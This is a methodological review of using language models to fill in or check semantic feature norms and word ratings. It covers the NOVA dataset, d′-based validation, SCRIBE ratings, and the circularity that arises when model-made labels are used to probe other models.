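People have occasionally checked whole tables by hand. For the Leuven norms, four raters judged hundreds of thousands of concept-feature pairs. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to check a table of thirty concepts, half tools and half reptiles or amphibians. GPT-3 first listed 580 features and then answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 17,400 pairs. Checking every pair raised the number of positive pairs from 786 to 7,845, or from 5 to 45 percent of the table.

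*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project that began with features people had listed. Its dataset is called NOVA (Norms Optimized Via AI). The concepts include 565 common object names from the Ecoset image collection, items from the McRae and Leuven norms, and some broader and narrower names, such as *animal* and *trout*. Suresh and colleagues (2026) published a journal version in *Topics in Cognitive Science* in April.

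Fifty crowd workers saw up to 75 words each and typed as many features as they could. On average, fewer than five people described each concept, compared with thirty for McRae. The team used GPT-3's embeddings of the phrases to merge near-identical ones, such as *is furry* and *feels furry*, but kept *is hairy* separate. This reduced about 25,000 features to 20,000, and the team kept a random sample of about 8,200 of these.

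The resulting table has over six million pairs. To choose a model to fill it in, the team had 556 crowd workers judge 10,545 randomly chosen pairs, with at least five judgements per pair. The team told the workers to accept a feature that is sometimes true, such as *brown* for a dog, but asked the models only whether the feature was true.

People disagreed about some 40 percent of the pairs. The team scored the models on the 6,122 pairs where everyone had agreed, using

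d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true pairs that a model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs it accepts. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing makes the two rates equal, which gives a d′ of 0. Flan-T5 XXL did best among the open models but tended to accept too many pairs. The team therefore had GPT-4o recheck every pair that Flan-T5 accepted, and kept only those that GPT-4o also accepted. This combination reached a d′ above 3, better than GPT-4o alone.

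| | People's lists only | After the models' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Features per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Features that belong to only one concept | 78% | 5% |

Much of this increase is plausible. Most people list *has a long neck* for little besides giraffes and swans, but when asked, they agree that a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too.

Flan-T5 reportedly accepted 534,010 pairs before GPT-4o's check, but that number is puzzling. Adding the pairs that people had listed gives almost exactly 700 features per concept, so either GPT-4o rejected hardly any pairs in the full table, or 534,010 is the count after its check.

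### How many of the new features are false?

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may explain some of the increase, but they consider a d′ above 3 good evidence that the labels are reliable. However, d′ combines misses and false positives into one number, so very different tables can have the same d′. The examples below assume a d′ of exactly 3 and a concept for which the models accepted 700 of 8,200 features.

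| True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | False features among the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 93.3% | 6.7% | about 535 |
| 84.1% | 2.3% | about 170 |
| 69.1% | 0.6% | about 45 |

Most features are false of most concepts, so even a low false-alarm rate adds many false features. d′ alone doesn't show which row is closest to NOVA. The test left out pairs that people disagreed about, and the models probably made more mistakes on those.

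To test whether the new features reflect how people see things, the team built 1,424 trials in which participants chose which of two words was more similar to a target. In every trial, NOVA and the table built only from people's lists chose different words. For *accordion*, NOVA chose *flute* and the people-only table chose *geyser*. The majority of 31 students agreed with NOVA in 86.2 percent of trials and with the people-only table in the other 13.8 percent. FastText's static embeddings agreed with the students in 60.4 percent.

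The checking clearly added information that matters to people's judgements. But the people-only table was a weak baseline, with fewer than five people per concept and more than half of its features removed at random. The test didn't include the McRae norms, the CSLB norms or embeddings from a contextual model. Because the trials were chosen for disagreement, 86.2 percent isn't an estimate of how often NOVA would match people in general. As in the tests of GPT-3's lists, a false feature could improve the score if most of the concept's category shares it.

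### Estimating ratings

Ratings are easier to validate than lists, because a researcher can compare numbers for the same words on the same scale. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, advise against publishing a model's ratings unless someone has tested the procedure against human ratings. If no human ratings exist, they recommend collecting them for several thousand words. New ratings have the advantage that no model has trained on them. A model that has seen published ratings may reproduce them and do worse on other words.

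Fine-tuning, or training the model further on some of the human ratings, sometimes helps a lot. It raised the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of English word familiarity from 0.8 to 0.9. Fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings was enough for the model to agree with people about the age at which Spanish speakers learn a word as closely as people agree with each other. Fine-tuning made little difference to the same age estimates in English. A model fine-tuned on English familiarity ratings also did worse on Spanish, German and Dutch, so each language needs to be checked separately.

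Conde and colleagues also recommend a substitution analysis, which replaces human ratings with a model's and tests whether the model's ratings still predict another measure, such as reaction times. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) makes a similar comparison using ten dimensions of meaning. Both human and model ratings helped explain how a speaker's brain activity corresponded to a listener's, but the models did less well on animacy, emotion and social meaning.

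In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open models rate words on Binder's 65 dimensions and averaged the results. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.77 with Binder's human ratings, higher than any single model's. The same method can rate a word in its sentence, so *knife* can get different scores when someone chops vegetables and when someone cuts himself. The researchers tested this by having 921 people rate 323 word-dimension pairs, with the word alone and in sentences written to strengthen or weaken its connection to the dimension. The models' ratings reached 75 to 81 percent of the highest correlation possible given the disagreement among people.

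But the models also gave lower ratings than people did. For words on their own, the models averaged 2.18 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.23 for people. A correlation does not reflect this difference. A researcher who counted every rating above 3 as a feature would get many fewer features from the models.

It also matters whose ratings a model is supposed to reproduce. *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models* (Peng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) collected Chinese ratings for translations of Binder's words. The correlation between the English and Chinese ratings averaged about 0.60 across dimensions, but was close to zero for surprise. A single set of model ratings can't match both groups on a dimension like surprise.

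Researchers are still collecting human ratings on a large scale. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 378 people for *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. Simple regressions on representations learned from text predicted the sensory and movement ratings with an average rank correlation of 0.62, and did better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

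### Objections to replacing participants

Conde and colleagues recommend using models only to supplement human ratings, and not relying on them for words that people haven't rated. This doesn't fit well with the last step of their own procedure, in which a fine-tuned model rates words that have no human ratings. Following the recommendation would also remove most of the savings from using a model. A reasonable compromise is to use model ratings for unrated words only when those words resemble ones on which the model has passed a test.

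One of their reasons is validity. A person's rating of how strongly *coffee* is connected with smell is a human judgement by definition, even if nobody knows how the person arrived at it. A model's rating needs separate evidence that it measures the same thing, particularly since language models aren't trained on smells. Averages may also hide systematic errors, such as GPT-4's overrating of the similarity of opposites.

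Another problem is that thirty runs of GPT-3 are not equivalent to thirty participants. Conde and colleagues suggest that a single model response may be more like an average of several people's answers than like one person's, so a feature's frequency across runs may not show how many people would mention it. Companies also change or withdraw their models, after which nobody can exactly repeat a study that used them.

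In a 2023 study, Suresh and colleagues raised a different objection. They used three tasks to estimate the similarities among the thirty tools and reptiles. In people, the tasks gave similar results, even across languages and decades. Similarities based on Belgian students' feature lists accounted for 96 percent of the variation in those based on American crowd workers' choices between two words, and the lowest figure for any two tasks was 72 percent. In GPT-3, similarities from direct ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in those from either other task. Suresh and colleagues conclude that such a model may have no stable set of concepts behind its answers.

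If so, norms from a model depend heavily on which question the researcher asked. But the study covers only tools and reptiles, which are very different, so much of the agreement in people could come from separating the two categories. GPT-3 is also far behind current models, which may be more consistent. GPT-3's checked feature lists accounted for 89 percent of the variation in similarities from the Belgian lists, so the objection is weaker for checking features than for asking a model directly how similar two things are.

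### When one model labels the test for another

For probing, the main risk is that the labels are no longer independent of the models under test. If GPT-4o labels which concepts have a feature, a probe trained on another language model's embeddings is scored on how well it predicts GPT-4o's labels. Both models were trained on similar text, so they may make the same mistakes.

Suppose a set of norms includes 30 reptiles. Twenty-six have teeth, and the other four, all turtles and tortoises, do not. A language model wrongly labels all 30 as having teeth. Scored against these labels, a probe that makes the same mistake gets an F1 of 1. A probe that correctly leaves out the turtles and tortoises has a recall of 26/30 and an F1 of 0.93. With correct labels, the two F1 scores would be reversed.

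Random labelling errors tend to lower every probe's score. Shared errors are worse because they can raise a wrong probe's score, which then looks like evidence that the embeddings encode the feature.

How much errors in a language model's labels matter depends on the comparison. Oneata and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to compare models trained on pictures with models trained on text. Errors that come from text should help the text models, so such errors can't easily explain why the best image models did just as well. But errors that give a whole category the same feature could help both kinds of model.

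Brain research has a similar problem. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used the SCRIBE ratings to find out why embeddings from LLaMA2-7B predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They compared how much of the variation in brain activity each set of numbers explains alone (r²_L for LLaMA and r²_S for SCRIBE) and together:

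shared part = r²_L + r²_S − r²_L+S.

The shared part was 71 percent of what LLaMA's embeddings explained and 98 percent of what the ratings explained. Kolling and Toneva take this as evidence that much of LLaMA's match with the brain is associated with meaning that people can interpret.

However, two of the four models that produced the ratings belong to the Llama family. Kolling and Toneva point to SCRIBE's agreement with human ratings, but acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a contribution specific to language models. Agreement at 80 percent of the ceiling means the ratings capture about 64 percent of the consistent variation in people's ratings, which leaves room for such a contribution. Still, the result isn't purely circular, because the shared part has to predict brain activity, though it's uncertain whether that part should be called human meaning.

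Tikhomirova and Wulff avoided the problem in their probing study. Apart from statistics about how words are used, the measures they predicted came from people's ratings or performance on tasks, not from a language model.

### Which checks help?

A common check is whether the model accepts the features that people already listed. Suppose people listed *lays eggs* for 40 animals, and two models each accept those 40 and add 50 more. If all the animals added by the first model lay eggs and none of those added by the second do, both models have a recall of 100 percent, but the second has a precision of only 44 percent. GPT-4o's recall of 94 to 100 percent on a selection of McRae features therefore provides no evidence about its false positives. It may not even show how many true features GPT-4o misses, because people list the most salient features, which are probably the easiest to recognize.

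People have to judge both pairs the model accepted and pairs it rejected to measure both kinds of error. A random sample contains few accepted pairs, so it is better to sample the two groups separately and report an error rate for each. If 10 of 200 sampled accepted pairs are false, about 5 percent of the new labels are wrong. The sample should also include difficult pairs, such as turtles and teeth, because almost any model will reject easy ones, such as alligators and wheels.

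The people who do the checking should answer without seeing the model's answers or using a language model themselves. Conde and colleagues warn that participants in online studies may now use language models to respond. They suggest checking whether anyone's answers agree more closely with a popular model's than with other participants'. Without this check, a human audit could reintroduce the circularity it was meant to detect.

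Repeating the analysis on human labels alone is the most direct test of whether the model's labels changed the conclusion. NOVA's human judgements are too sparse for this, because 10,545 pairs spread over 8,200 features average little more than one pair per feature. They can show how reliable the labels are overall, but they can't be used to train or test a probe for a single feature such as *has teeth*. Using the original lists would bring back the omissions, so the best labels for this test are complete human judgements of a few features.

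Combining language models helps less than it seems to. In NOVA, checking with GPT-4o improved agreement with people on the test pairs, and in SCRIBE, averaging four models worked better than using any one of them. This removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all the models learned from similar text. Asking the same model again, or rewording the question, tests only whether its answers are stable.

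### Completeness or independence?

The loss of independence matters more for some uses of the labels than for others. Researchers choosing words for an experiment or building a bottleneck model mainly need labels that are accurate enough, and language models often write the attributes for bottleneck models anyway. Researchers probing a language model also need labels that are independent of language models, and that independence was one reason for using feature norms.

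Human lists have their own bias, since they omit so many true features that a probe's correct predictions can be scored as errors. Of the methods described here, NOVA seems the most promising for probing. People supply the feature vocabulary, so each feature at least came to someone's mind, and models decide which features apply to each concept. But NOVA's labels are better suited to finding features worth studying than to proving that a language model encodes them.

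For that last step, complete human labels may be affordable. NOVA paid crowd workers $1.40 for about 110 judgements. At that rate, five judgements per pair would cost about $400,000 for the whole table, but only about $50 for a single feature across all 786 concepts. A study whose conclusions depend on twenty features could have people check every label for those features for about $1,000, before platform fees.
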